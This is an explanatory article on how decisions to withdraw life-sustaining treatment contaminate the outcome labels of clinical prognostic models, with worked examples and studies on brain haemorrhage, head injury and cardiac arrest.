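# How treatment decisions bias clinical prognostic models

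## How a treatment decision becomes part of a patient's recorded outcome

A clinical prognostic model is a statistical or machine-learning model that predicts a patient's outcome from data available now. The outcome might be death within a month, a heart attack within ten years or waking from a coma. Doctors use these models to tell patients and families what to expect, to choose between treatments and, in intensive care, to help decide whether treatment is worth continuing.

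Researchers build almost all clinical prognostic models in the same way. They gather past patients' records, which include age, test results and examination findings, and label each record with the recorded outcome that the model has to predict. An algorithm adjusts the model until its predictions fit the labels as closely as possible, and the researchers then test the model on records they had held back.

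Training a prognostic model on recorded outcomes works well when the outcome reflects the patient's illness. For many seriously ill patients, it also reflects a decision by their doctors. The doctors judged that the patient would not recover and stopped treatment, and the patient died. The database records this death the same way as that of a patient who died despite full treatment.

Treatment limitation is the general term for a decision to withhold, restrict or stop treatment, including a do-not-resuscitate order. Withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy (WLST), a common form, means stopping treatment that keeps a patient alive, such as a ventilator, and death usually follows. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer (2025), in *Perils of Label Indeterminacy*, studied 2,676 patients at one American hospital who had survived the first hours after a cardiac arrest. For 1,650 of them, nobody could know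 whether they would have recovered if treatment had continued, because life-sustaining therapy was withdrawn.

### From a pessimistic prediction to a recorded death

The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948. His standard example was a bank that collapses because its customers believe a rumour that it will. In medicine, the term covers any prediction that makes the predicted outcome more likely because people act on it.

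*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (Mertens, 2024) lists four conditions for a prediction to fulfil itself. People must find the prediction credible, they must act on it, the outcome must be sensitive to what they do, and the prediction must come true as a result. A coma prognosis can meet all four within a few days. For example, a neurologist reads a test as a sign of severe brain damage, the family trusts the neurologist, they agree together to stop the ventilator, and the patient dies.

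Many medical predictions lead to treatment that makes them less likely to come true. A woman who learns that she carries a BRCA mutation, which raises the risk of breast cancer, may have her breasts removed to prevent it. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) point out in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that doctors often treat patients with a bad expected outcome more aggressively, but may reserve a burdensome or scarce treatment for patients with a good one. Life support is burdensome and sometimes scarce, so doctors tend to give less of it to patients they expect to do badly.

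A doctor's pessimism about a patient may not rest on firm evidence. *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments*, a 2026 review of research on severe brain injury, found that poor prognosis was a central reason for withdrawing life-sustaining treatment. Withdrawal often came within days of admission, although doctors often acknowledged being uncertain that early. The Neurocritical Care Society recommends waiting at least 72 hours for this reason. Doctors also differ in what they consider a life worth living. *Burying our mistakes*, a 2020 article on prognosis after brain injury, cites a study in which the share of patients withdrawn from treatment within three days ranged from 30.4% to more than 90%. Two similar patients could therefore have different recorded outcomes because different doctors treated them.

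### Two questions that share one label

A doctor who asks for a comatose patient's chance of recovery could mean the chance under usual care, which includes the usual readiness to stop treatment, or the chance if treatment continued. Families deciding about a ventilator need to know the chance if treatment continued, but a model fitted to ordinary hospital records estimates the chance under usual care.

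The answers to such questions can differ widely even when no treatment is withdrawn. In *Prediction meets causal inference*, van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020) used the records of 2,045 Dutch dialysis patients to estimate the ten-year prognosis of a fifty-year-old starting haemodialysis. If transplants remained as available as in recent years, about 43% of such patients would die within ten years. If nobody received a transplant, 59% to 62% would die, depending on the method. The chance of dying before getting a transplant was about 34%. Each figure is a reasonable answer to "what is my prognosis?", and the patient cannot tell which one the doctor has given.

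*From algorithms to action*, a 2024 article on cancer care, explains that an ordinary outcome model assumes doctors will keep making the same decisions as before. Using the model to change those decisions breaks the assumption. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024), in *The risks of risk assessment*, describe a pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low-risk. These patients had done well because hospitals treated them intensively, so sending them home based on that prediction would have been dangerous. Withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment (WLST) causes the opposite error. Patients look less likely to recover than they are because doctors stopped treating earlier patients like them.

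Let X stand for a patient's recorded characteristics. Let A = 1 if doctors continue treatment and A = 0 if they withdraw it. Let Y = 1 if the database records a recovery and Y = 0 if it does not. Each patient also has two potential outcomes, Y(1) if treatment continues and Y(0) if it stops, but only one of them happens. Withdrawing treatment prevents anyone from ever observing Y(1), so a label that depends on Y(1) cannot be known and is called an indeterminate label. Schoeffer and colleagues compare this to a bank's lending records. The bank finds out whether a person repays a loan only if it lends the money, and studying rejected applicants more closely will not reveal whether they would have repaid.

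The question about usual care asks for P(Y = 1 | X), the probability of a recorded recovery among patients with characteristics X. The question about continued treatment asks for P(Y(1) = 1 | X). If withdrawal always ends in death, so that Y(0) = 0, the two have a simple connection:

P(Y = 1 | X) = P(A = 1 | X) × P(Y(1) = 1 | A = 1, X)

The probability of a recorded recovery is the probability that doctors continue treatment, multiplied by the probability that the patient recovers if they do. The first probability, P(A = 1 | X), describes doctors' decisions for patients with recorded characteristics X. Its estimate is called a propensity score.

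A model that treats every death as a poor outcome estimates the patient's chance of recovering with continued treatment multiplied by the chance that doctors continue it (the propensity score). Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, write that such models largely learn when physicians limited treatment in the past, rather than patients' true potential to recover. The size of this effect in a given hospital depends on how much the propensity score varies between patients. If doctors continued treatment for the same share of every kind of patient, the model would still rank patients correctly but would underestimate every patient's chance of recovery.

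### A hundred comatose patients

Suppose that 100 comatose patients arrive at a hospital, 40 with milder injuries and 60 with severe ones. If treatment continued, half of those with milder injuries would recover, as would one in ten of those with severe injuries. Doctors continue treatment for 20 patients in the milder group and 10 in the severe group. For simplicity, assume that the patients whose treatment continues are just like the others in their group.

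| | Milder | Severe | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Would recover if treatment continued | 20 | 6 | 26 |
| Treatment continued | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Recoveries in the database | 10 | 1 | 11 |

The true recovery rate under continued treatment is 26%, but a researcher who counts every withdrawal as a poor outcome gets 11%. The error is proportionally larger for severe patients, who appear to have a 1.7% chance of recovery when they really have 10%, than for milder patients, who appear to have 25% when they really have 50%. A milder patient's real chance is five times that of a severe patient, but in the database it is fifteen times as high. All of this threefold increase arises because doctors continued treatment for half of the milder patients but only a sixth of the severe ones.

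Dropping the 70 withdrawn patients does not correct the estimate. It gives 11 out of 30, or 37%, which is too high because two-thirds of the remaining patients are milder cases, compared with 40% of the original hundred. Van Geloven and colleagues found a similar practice in research on ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the heart and lungs. A review of 58 studies of prognostic models for ECMO found that all included only patients who had received it, even though the stated main aim of 11 was to help doctors decide whom to put on it.

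Dropping patients does less harm if the researcher analyzes the milder and severe groups separately. Among the patients whose treatment continued, 10 of 20 milder ones recovered and 1 of 10 severe ones did, and these rates are correct. Applying them to the original 40 milder and 60 severe patients gives 26% again. Inverse probability weighting gives the same figure by counting each observed patient more heavily the less likely such patients were to be observed. Both methods work only because of two conditions built into the example.

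Positivity is the condition that every kind of patient has some chance of continued treatment. If the doctors had withdrawn treatment from all 60 severe patients, the database would contain no information about how many of them could have recovered, and any estimate would be a guess based on the milder group.

No unmeasured confounding means that the database contains everything that both influenced the decision and bears on recovery. Suppose instead that the doctors noticed something they never wrote down, perhaps a slight response during an examination, and continued treatment for the 20 milder patients who looked most promising. If 14 of them recover, and 6 of the 20 whose treatment stopped would have recovered had it continued, the recorded recovery rate for milder patients is 70%, while the true rate is still 50%. No analysis of the database alone could detect the difference. Schoeffer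 and colleagues call both conditions often unrealistic, which is easy to understand at the bedside, where doctors are expected to notice things that are not on the chart.

### Why the usual measures of accuracy do not catch the error

A model trained on bad labels may still perform well on standard measures such as AUC, calibration and the Brier score. The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, and 0.5 is chance. Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, so about 20% of the patients given a 20% chance of recovery should recover. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between predicted probability and outcome, with recovery as 1 and non-recovery as 0, so lower is better. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI to support medical decisions* (2024) classes AUC as a measure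 of discrimination, meaning how well a model separates patients with and without the outcome, and the Brier score as a measure of overall performance.

All of these compare predictions with labels, so they are only as reliable as the labels. Suppose a "database model" for the hundred patients predicts 25% for milder patients and 1.7% for severe ones, matching the recorded outcomes. A second model, the "recovery model", predicts the true rates, 50% and 10%.

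| | Database model | Recovery model |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, recorded outcomes | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| AUC, outcomes under continued treatment | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Brier score, recorded outcomes | 0.085 | 0.114 |
| Brier score, outcomes under continued treatment | 0.183 | 0.154 |

AUC cannot distinguish the models, because both rank milder patients above severe ones and AUC depends only on the order. It is even higher on the contaminated labels than on the true ones. The Brier score and calibration do distinguish the models, but on the recorded outcomes both are better for the wrong one. The database model predicts 11 recoveries, exactly the number in the database, while the recovery model predicts 26 and looks far too optimistic. Only the rows for outcomes under continued treatment would correct this, and no hospital that practises WLST has the data to fill them in.

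Testing a model only on patients whose outcome is known removes the false labels, but it excludes the patients doctors were most pessimistic about. Shen and colleagues found that models with similar AUCs on patients with known outcomes could differ substantially in their Brier scores on those patients and in the probabilities they predicted for the other patients.

### Mistakes that leave no trace

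The same problem affects single tests, such as a brain recording or a scan. The most important figure for these tests is the false-positive rate. A positive result predicts a poor outcome, so the false-positive rate is the share of patients who recover although the test predicted that they would not. *Neuroprognostication in unconscious patients after cardiac arrest*, a review from October 2026, calls a test highly specific for poor outcome if this rate is below 5%.

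Mertens, King and colleagues (2021) argue in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* that WLST hides these errors. If a test wrongly predicts a poor outcome and doctors withdraw treatment, the patient dies and the test appears to have been right. A wrong prediction of a good outcome is visible, because treatment continues and the patient does badly. Mertens and colleagues call the prophecy "transformative" when the patient would otherwise have recovered, and "operative" when the outcome would have been poor anyway and the prediction changed only how it came about. Of the 70 patients in the example whose treatment was withdrawn, 15 would have recovered and 55 would not, but their records look alike.

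Most discussion of self-fulfilling prophecies concerns the 15 patients for whom the test was wrong. The more original part of the argument is about the other 55. The test was correct for them, but nobody can tell which patients they are, so none of the 70 deaths is evidence that the test works. Mertens and colleagues add that brain death is the extreme case, because the diagnosis almost always leads to withdrawal of treatment and there is almost never a chance to catch an error.

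The more closely doctors follow a test, the more accurate it appears. In the example, suppose a test predicts a poor outcome for all 60 severe patients. Six of the 26 patients who could recover are among them, so the test's true false-positive rate is 23%. The database contains 11 recoveries, one of them in a severe patient, so the recorded rate is 9%. If doctors had trusted the test completely and withdrawn treatment from all 60, the recorded rate would be zero and the test would appear highly specific.

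Mertens and colleagues trace three routes by which these errors get into research. First, errors carry over from an old test to a new one when doctors withdraw treatment on the basis of the old test while researchers evaluate the new one, even if the doctors never see the new result. One established test, which checks whether electrical signals from a nerve reach the brain, has an estimated false-positive rate of 7.7%. Second, doctors may also see the new result and act on it, which can bring about the outcome it predicts. In a review they cite, only 9 of 73 studies reported keeping the results from the treating physicians. Third, once a test is in routine use, its results and the patients' outcomes accumulate in a dataset that appears well suited to machine learning. An algorithm trained on that dataset learns the judgements already built into the test, and the bias may grow each time this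 cycle repeats.

The 2023 *Guidelines for Neuroprognostication in Comatose Adult Survivors of Cardiac Arrest* rated studies as having a high risk of this bias if they placed no restrictions on withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment (WLST) and doctors probably used the test under study. It gave a moderate rating even to studies that kept the test results from doctors or delayed WLST for at least 72 hours.

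*Neuroprognostication in unconscious patients after cardiac arrest* notes that studies from countries where withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment is not routine, for cultural or religious reasons, have reported comparable accuracy. This is reassuring about the tests those studies examined. Mertens and colleagues recommend research of this kind, but warn that intensive care in those countries can differ in other ways, including pressure on resources and how long doctors attempt resuscitation. A patient who dies there after "continued treatment" may therefore not have had the treatment that the label implies.

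Hidden errors may also make doctors more pessimistic. Doctors regularly meet patients who survived with terrible disabilities after an overly hopeful prognosis, but never those who would have recovered if their prognosis had not been too bleak. Mertens and colleagues present this as a risk and do not measure it, but it is hard to think of an equal pressure towards optimism.

### Why doctors cannot simply continue treatment for everyone

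The ethicist Dominic Wilkinson argued in 2009 that self-fulfilling prophecies are inevitable wherever doctors limit treatment based on an uncertain prognosis. Suppose patients with a certain condition have a 1% chance of survival with full intensive care, and one family in ten asks for treatment to continue. Survival in the whole group falls to 0.1%. Acting on the prediction has raised the recorded death rate that the next doctor will read about, even though nobody made a mistake and the families may have chosen well. The only ways to avoid this are to withdraw treatment solely from patients who are certain to die, or never to withdraw it.

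He did not think this makes withdrawal wrong. The right decision depends on the evidence at the time, so stopping treatment can be right even if the patient would have survived. The patient may also consider some outcomes worse than death. In one of his illustrations, death after withdrawal has a value of 0 and survival without impairment a value of 1. Continued treatment carries a 10% chance of severe impairment, valued at −0.5, and a 10% chance of a drawn-out death in hospital, valued at −0.3. The expected harm is 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.08, so withdrawal is the better choice if the chance of unimpaired survival is below 8%. Another patient might choose different values, which could change this threshold. The calculation also requires the chance of recovery under continued treatment, which past withdrawals obscure.

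Wilkinson saw that as a serious problem of both knowledge and honesty. A doctor who tells a family that nobody in this condition has ever survived may be describing patients who all had their treatment stopped. He wanted doctors to separate survival rates under full treatment from survival rates under limited treatment. Mertens objects to his calling these prophecies "self-reinforcing", because the term blurs the difference between a death that the prediction caused and one that would have happened anyway. They largely agree on the practical question. A withdrawal can be entirely justified and still produce a recorded outcome that researchers should not trust. In *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026) warn that an AI system that learns from the results of its own advice could make the problem worse, and suggest giving less statistical weight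 to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced.

The most direct way to get outcome labels unaffected by withdrawal would be to continue treatment for every patient and see who recovers. In the example, this would save 15 of the 70 patients whose treatment was withdrawn. The other 55 would die later or survive in a poor state, some of them permanently unconscious. Radboudumc, a Dutch university hospital, states the standard ethical objection in its note on the research by Mertens and her co-authors, which is that the alternative to self-fulfilling prophecies is to keep some patients alive in conditions they would never have accepted. Randomly assigning patients with an apparently hopeless prognosis to continued treatment raises the same objection, as does overriding a family that wants to stop.

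The remaining option is to learn from patients whose treatment continued anyway, because a family refused withdrawal or a hospital had a different policy. Wilkinson recommended following these patients up and reporting their outcomes separately. They are unlikely to be typical, since they may be younger or fitter than the rest. Their treatment may also be less complete than it appears, because a doctor who agreed to keep the ventilator on may have persuaded the family against resuscitation if the heart stops.

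## Brain haemorrhage and head injury: severity scores and early limits on care

An intracerebral haemorrhage (ICH) is a stroke in which a blood vessel bursts and blood collects inside the brain. It makes up 10% to 15% of strokes, and close to half of the patients die within 30 days. Within hours, doctors often have to tell the family what to expect, based on little more than a scan and a short examination. Severity scores turn those findings into an estimated chance of death.

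Researchers built the widely used ICH score from the records of every patient with an acute haemorrhage who came to the University of California, San Francisco in 1997 and 1998. *The ICH score* (2001) describes how they used logistic regression to find which characteristics independently predicted death within 30 days, then gave each one points according to the strength of the association. One is the patient's score on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which rates eye opening, speech and movement from 3 (no response) to 15 (fully alert).

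| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Glasgow Coma Scale of 3 or 4 | 2 |
| Glasgow Coma Scale of 5 to 12 | 1 |
| Age 80 or over | 1 |
| At least 30 cm³ of blood | 1 |
| Blood in the ventricles, the brain's fluid-filled spaces | 1 |
| Bleeding in the brainstem or cerebellum | 1 |

None of the 26 patients with no points died within 30 days. The death rate was 13% with one point, 26% with two, 72% with three and 97% with four, and all six patients with five points died. A 70-year-old with a coma scale score of 8 and 40 cm³ of blood, some of it in the ventricles, has three points, so the family may hear that the chance of death is 72%.

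That 72% is the share of San Francisco patients with three points who died under whatever treatment they received, so it includes any deaths that followed an early decision to stop treatment. Morgenstern, Zahuranec and colleagues (2015), in *Full medical support for intracerebral hemorrhage*, point out that none of the usual models account for early decisions to limit treatment. They also suggest that the pessimism might start with the CT scan, where blood is so conspicuous that a doctor who sees the scan first may form an opinion about survival before examining the patient.

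### Early do-not-resuscitate orders and the accuracy of the scores

In *Withdrawal of support in intracerebral hemorrhage may lead to self-fulfilling prophecies*, Becker and colleagues (2001) studied 87 consecutive patients with bleeding in the upper part of the brain. Thirty died, 23 of them after doctors withdrew support. When the researchers added withdrawal of support to their model of outcome, the other variables no longer had predictive value. They concluded that the level of medical support was the most important prognostic variable.

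The regression is weaker evidence than it seems. Withdrawing support from patients this ill invariably leads to death, as Becker and colleagues write, so the variable for withdrawal accounts for 23 of the deaths by itself. Only 7 deaths, among the other 64 patients, are left for age, coma and the size of the bleed to explain. The model would have given much the same result if all 23 patients would have died even with continued support.

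Becker and colleagues also gave neurologists and neurosurgeons case histories without the patients' outcomes. The doctors generally saw no hope of a good outcome, which was too pessimistic. The cases appear to have been ones that turned out better than expected, so they show that doctors can be wrong but not how often.

In a larger study, *Do-not-resuscitate orders and predictive models after intracerebral hemorrhage*, Zahuranec, Morgenstern and colleagues (2010) checked three models' predictions against deaths among 487 patients in Texas and San Francisco. They separated patients by whether they had an early do-not-resuscitate (DNR) order, which 35% did. Formally, such an order means only that staff will not attempt resuscitation if the heart stops.

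| Deaths within 30 days | All patients | Early DNR order | No early DNR order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 42.7% | 83.5% | 20.8% |
| Predicted by the ICH score | 39.9% | 64.8% | 26.6% |
| Predicted by the Cincinnati model | 40.4% | 57.2% | 31.4% |
| Predicted by the ICH grading scale | 53.9% | 77.8% | 41.1% |

Across all patients, the ICH score's predicted death rate was off by less than three percentage points, but only because two errors nearly cancelled out. The score predicted too few deaths among patients with an early order limiting care and too many among the rest. A hospital that checked only the overall figure would probably have been satisfied with the score.

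These numbers do not establish that the orders caused the extra deaths. Doctors may write orders for patients who are sicker in ways the score does not count, and that could produce the same table even if the orders caused no deaths. For example, the score gives no points for heart failure, dementia or any age below 80.

Comparing hospitals avoids part of this problem, because ambulance crews do not choose a hospital by how often its doctors write DNR orders. Hemphill, Newman and colleagues (2004), in *Hospital usage of early do-not-resuscitate orders and outcome after intracerebral hemorrhage*, used a database of admissions to California's nonfederal hospitals. Patients were more likely to survive in hospitals that wrote fewer DNR orders in the first 24 hours. Even patients who had no order died more often in hospitals that wrote many. An order cannot harm a patient without one, so Morgenstern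 and colleagues interpreted a hospital's rate of early orders as a sign of how intensively it treats these patients in general. Hospitals with many early orders could also have fewer specialists or sicker patients, which the comparison cannot fully rule out.

After an English hospital introduced a package of urgent treatments for brain haemorrhage, survival improved markedly. Minhas, Sammut-Powell and colleagues (2021) report in *Are do-not-resuscitate orders associated with limitations of care beyond their intended purpose* that a fall in DNR orders within the first 24 hours mediated the improvement. But the package changed the treatment as well as the orders, and doctors have less reason to write a DNR order when they see a patient respond to treatment.

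Withholding and withdrawing treatment also tend to affect different patients. *Treatment‐Limiting Decisions in Neurointensive Care*, a study from February 2026, covers 694 patients with various brain conditions, 174 of whom had limits placed on their treatment. Doctors withheld treatment from 50 patients, who were older and had more chronic illness than the others, and withdrew it from 124, who had been more deeply unconscious on arrival. Withholding could therefore lead a model trained on such records to exaggerate the effects of age and chronic illness, while withdrawal could lead it to exaggerate the effect of coma.

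### Five days of full support

Morgenstern and colleagues tested the ICH score on patients whose doctors intended to treat them fully. Between 2009 and 2013 they enrolled 109 people at five American hospitals where full early treatment was normal practice. All scored 12 or less on the coma scale and had no DNR order or withdrawal of support planned for the first five days. The study was observational and did not forbid DNR orders, and seven patients received one within five days.

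The patients' ICH scores predicted that 50% would die within 30 days, but only 20.2% did, a difference of 29.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 21.5 to 37.7). Patients with higher scores still died more often than those with lower ones, so the score still ranked patients by risk, but its predicted probabilities of death were far too high.

Many of the survivors were badly disabled. Of the 107 patients whom the researchers could follow to 90 days, 29 had died, 23 were bedridden and needed help with all daily activities, and another 23 had moderately severe disability. The remaining 32 (30%) could at least walk without another person's help. About two of these 32 had started with four points on the ICH score, which implied a 97% chance of death. At 30 days, 41 patients had been bedridden, and many of them no longer were by 90 days, mostly because they had improved.

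The cohort was a selected group. Of 417 patients who were unconscious enough to qualify and had no earlier DNR order, 148 received an order before day five and did not enter the study. Another 160 were missed for other reasons, such as no relative being available to consent. The patients with DNR orders before day five were older than those enrolled (73 against 62 years) and more deeply unconscious, with a median coma scale score of 5 against 7.

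Morgenstern and colleagues argue that the comparison is somewhat protected against this selection because it measures each patient against the death rate for that patient's own score. This gives little protection here, because the score does not reflect the typical differences between the two groups. Coma scale values of 5 and 7 each add one point, and ages 62 and 73 each add none.

A rough calculation can leave out the 160 missed patients and assume that the 148 had the same ICH scores as the 109. If all 257 had received full support, about 106 of the 148 (72%) would have had to die for the score's predicted 50% mortality to be correct. That rate is high but possible for older patients in deep coma, so selection could account for a large part of the gap, and perhaps all of it.

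Better care may also explain why fewer patients died than the ICH score predicted. The score is based on patients treated in 1997 and 1998, and doctors had since become better at controlling blood pressure and at intensive care for brain injuries. Zahuranec and colleagues' patients were treated after those patients but before the later cohort. Among those without early orders, mortality was only about 6 percentage points lower than the score predicted, compared with 30 points in the later cohort. The later patients were more severely ill, which made a larger gap possible, but better treatment may also have widened it. A control group treated at the same time would have helped to separate these explanations. Morgenstern and colleagues suggested a randomized trial of changing doctors' behaviour as the next step.

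One flaw works in the opposite direction, because the plan was to give full support for only five days, and doctors eventually moved 17 of the 109 patients to comfort care. Some of the 22 deaths within 30 days probably followed those decisions. If full support had continued, mortality could have been even lower, although some of the extra survivors would have been severely disabled.

### Deaths after head injury and the hospitals where they happen

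Traumatic brain injury (TBI) is damage from an outside force, such as a fall or a road accident. Most patients who die of it in intensive care die after a decision to withdraw life-sustaining treatment (WLST). *Outcome in Patients with Isolated Moderate to Severe Traumatic Brain Injury* (Jochems, van Wessem and colleagues, 2018) reports 55 hospital deaths in Utrecht, 45 of them after WLST. Doctors made the decision on the day of admission for 18 of the 45, including six who were still in the emergency department. Some patients were sedated at the time, so doctors had not been able to assess their neurological state properly.

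In earlier studies reviewed by Jochems and colleagues, between 45.0% and 86.6% of deaths followed withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy. The timing varies even more. *Burying our mistakes* cites a wide range for withdrawal within three days, drawn from six Canadian trauma centres. *Factors associated with withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Côte, Turgeon and colleagues, 2011) reports 228 deaths among 720 patients, 120 from each centre. Because fewer than a third of the patients died, the range must describe how quickly the centres withdrew treatment when they did so, not the share of all patients.

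Among patients who died in those centres, the odds that death had followed withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment (WLST) were about 88% lower if surgeons had opened the skull. Surgery may have made doctors more willing to continue treatment, or surgeons may have operated on the patients they thought they could save. Either way, a model trained on the records could attribute some of the benefit of continued treatment to the operation.

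Hospitals that withdraw life-sustaining treatment (WLST) more often do not always have higher mortality. Niemeyer, Jochems and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical outcomes and end-of-life treatment in 596 patients*, compared hospitals in Utrecht and Rotterdam. WLST preceded 63 of 76 deaths in Utrecht (83%) and 60 of 94 in Rotterdam (64%), yet in-hospital mortality was similar, at 28% in Utrecht and 29% in Rotterdam. The two hospitals may have withdrawn treatment mainly from patients who would have died anyway. However, Rotterdam's patients had somewhat more severe injuries, which could hide an effect of withdrawal on mortality.

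Some of the variation has little to do with the injury. The review *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments* describes an American study of 37,931 patients. Patients with Medicare, the public insurance mainly for people over 65, were 55% more likely than privately insured patients to have life-sustaining treatment withdrawn, and uninsured patients were 36% more likely. Age may explain part of the Medicare figure, but it less obviously explains the figure for the uninsured. In another study in the review, age predicted early withdrawal more strongly than the severity of the injury at admission. If older patients lose treatment sooner, a model will overestimate the danger of age.

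### Matching patients who died with patients whose treatment continued

The American study TRACK-TBI enrolled head-injury patients at 18 trauma centres and followed them for a year. Researchers used its data to estimate what might have happened to patients who died after withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment if that treatment had continued.

The data covered 1,392 intensive care patients over seven and a half years, according to *Brain injured patients may be taken off life support too soon* (Harvard Gazette, 2024). Ninety of them died after withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment (WLST). Sanders and colleagues (2024), in *Recovery Potential in Patients Who Died After Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Treatment*, used demographic and clinical characteristics to give every patient a propensity score for withdrawal. They paired patients who had died after WLST with patients who had a similar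 score but whose treatment had continued, and used the second group's outcomes to estimate how the first group would have fared with continued treatment.

They found matches for 80 of the 90. Of the 56 comparison patients followed to six months, 31 (55%) had died, even though nobody withdrew their life support. More than 30% of the survivors, or at least 8 of the 56 patients (about one in seven), had regained at least partial independence, meaning they no longer needed someone with them nearly all day.

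Recovery depended heavily on how likely withdrawal had been. Among survivors with a propensity score below 27%, about half or more were partly independent by six months. In the group with scores between 27% and 70%, none were partly independent by six months, but two were living independently with some limitations by twelve months. The ten patients without a match were the oldest and most severely injured, and all died within a week of injury. Treatment was almost never continued for patients like them, so positivity fails and the study cannot estimate their chances of recovery.

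The 55% death rate is evidence against the strongest version of the self-fulfilling prophecy, in which withdrawal accounts for nearly all of these deaths. The recoveries suggest that some withdrawn patients would have done well with continued treatment. The reliability of both figures depends on why treatment continued for the comparison patients. A family may have refused withdrawal on religious grounds, a reason that has little to do with the injury. But if doctors continued because of promising signs missing from the study data, the comparison would overestimate how well the withdrawn patients would have done.

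The propensity scores may also include information from after the decision about withdrawing treatment. *Accounting for Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Treatment* (Healy, Edlow and Bodien, 2025) lists the number of medical complications among the six strongest predictors of withdrawal in TRACK-TBI. Complications build up during a hospital stay, so a patient who stayed for a month had more time to develop them than one who died on day five. Two patients with equal scores could therefore have been in quite different conditions when their doctors had to decide whether to withdraw treatment.

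Healy and colleagues also ran a simulation that shows how much the estimated rate of good outcomes depends on the reasons for withdrawing treatment. They generated 10,000 datasets of 500 patients, in which 27.5% of patients would have had a good outcome if treatment had continued for everyone. They then removed patients through withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment (WLST) under different assumptions and estimated the rate in three ways.

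| Who undergoes withdrawal | Counting withdrawals as poor outcomes | Dropping withdrawn patients | Inverse probability weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on recorded characteristics | 24.8% | 33.0% | 27.6% |
| Depends on recorded characteristics and one unrecorded one | 25.4% | 34.1% | 28.2% |
| Only patients who would have had a poor outcome | 27.5% | 36.9% | 34.8% |

Weighting works almost perfectly in the first row and well in the second. In the third, where doctors never withdraw treatment from anyone who could recover, the crude method is exactly right and weighting is 7 points too high. Matching has the same weakness, because it also treats patients whose treatment continued as stand-ins for those whose treatment stopped. Healy and colleagues consider the third situation clinically unlikely, since some severely injured patients do recover. They also warn that the sizes of the errors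 depend on the settings they chose. Real practice probably falls somewhere between these situations, with doctors having some ability to spot hopeless cases that the data do not capture.

Researchers have used the same approach for brain haemorrhage. *ISC* (Cardiovascular Business, 2013) reported on a conference presentation by David Tirschwell, who used propensity scores from 590 patients at one Seattle hospital. He and his colleagues concluded that a significant percentage of patients similar to those whose doctors had withdrawn life support might recover an acceptable level of function.

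### Recovery after the decision has passed

UPMC (2026), the University of Pittsburgh's hospital system, summarizes a newer, longer study in *Timing of Recovery After Severe Traumatic Brain Injury*. Shawn Eagle and colleagues followed head-injury patients at one hospital for 24 months. Of those still fully dependent three months after the injury, more than a third had regained at least partial independence by two years. Eagle says that patients who recover well often do not follow commands until close to two weeks after the injury, while life-sustaining treatment is often withdrawn within the first three days.

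A prognostic model's six-month outcome label can therefore be wrong even when nobody has withdrawn treatment, because some patients recorded as having poor outcomes are still recovering. The Pittsburgh study's patients also came from TRACK-TBI, so it is not an independent check on Sanders and colleagues. The third of patients who improved had already survived for three months, so that recovery rate does not apply to someone on the second day of a coma.

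UPMC also reports that some patients rated as high-risk by IMPACT, a standard prognostic model for head injury, later became independent. Some high-risk patients should do well even if the model is perfectly calibrated, so these recoveries alone do not show that its predicted risks are too high. Showing that would require comparing the number of high-risk patients who recovered when treatment continued with the number the model predicted.

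Some patients recover well despite very low coma scores. *Burying our mistakes* cites a review of 189 head-injury patients who arrived with a coma score of 3, the lowest possible. Six months later, 13% had a good functional outcome. *Favourable outcome in a subset of ultra-severe traumatic brain injury patients* (April 2026) found that a minority of patients with scores of 3 to 5 recovered almost completely. These patients tended to be young and free of serious illness, and their pupils were not both fixed.

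The pessimism looks much better founded for patients with the worst signs. *Glasgow coma scale-pupils at 24-hours as a reliable marker*, a study from July 2026, used a score that subtracts one point from the coma scale for each pupil that does not react to light. All 36 patients who still had the lowest score 24 hours after admission died in hospital. Early withdrawal of treatment cannot explain most of these deaths, since 27 patients met the criteria for brain death and four others left intensive care and died 48 to 238 days after the injury or admission. But with only 36 patients, the 95% confidence interval for the death rate runs from 90.3% to 100%.

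## Cardiac arrest: who recovers when life support continues

When the heart stops, the brain loses its blood supply and its cells soon run out of energy. Resuscitation may restart the heart, but many patients stay in a coma because of the resulting brain injury. According to *European Resuscitation Council and European Society of Intensive Care Medicine Guidelines 2025* (Nolan, Sandroni and colleagues, 2025), this injury causes about two-thirds of hospital deaths among patients who enter intensive care in a coma after an arrest outside hospital. Only a minority of the patients who die from brain injury die directly from it, through brain death. Most die after doctors conclude that a good recovery is very unlikely and withdraw life-sustaining therapy (WLST).

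Studies of brain haemorrhage and head injury mostly compare patients within health systems that practise WLST. Cardiac arrest research also includes studies from South Korea and some Italian communities, where doctors rarely withdraw treatment, so researchers can see how comatose patients fare when it continues.

### The tests and the two-sign rule

Patients usually receive sedatives at first, and those who wake typically do so within three or four days. Nolan and colleagues therefore recommend drawing no conclusion until the sedatives have worn off and at least 72 hours have passed since the heart restarted. If the patient still cannot obey commands, doctors look for six unfavourable signs.

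| Test | Unfavourable sign | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Eye reflexes | Neither pupil reacts to light and neither eye blinks when touched | 72 hours or later |
| Evoked potentials | Stimulating a nerve in each arm produces no response in the brain's cortex | 24 hours or later |
| EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity | Almost no activity, or bursts separated by near silence ("highly malignant") | After 24 hours |
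| Neuron-specific enolase (NSE), a protein that damaged nerve cells release | More than 60 micrograms per litre of blood | 48 or 72 hours |
| Observation | Continuous jerking throughout the body for at least 30 minutes | Within 72 hours |
| CT or MRI scan | Widespread damage from lack of oxygen | CT again at 72 to 96 hours if the first was clear; MRI on days 2 to 7 |

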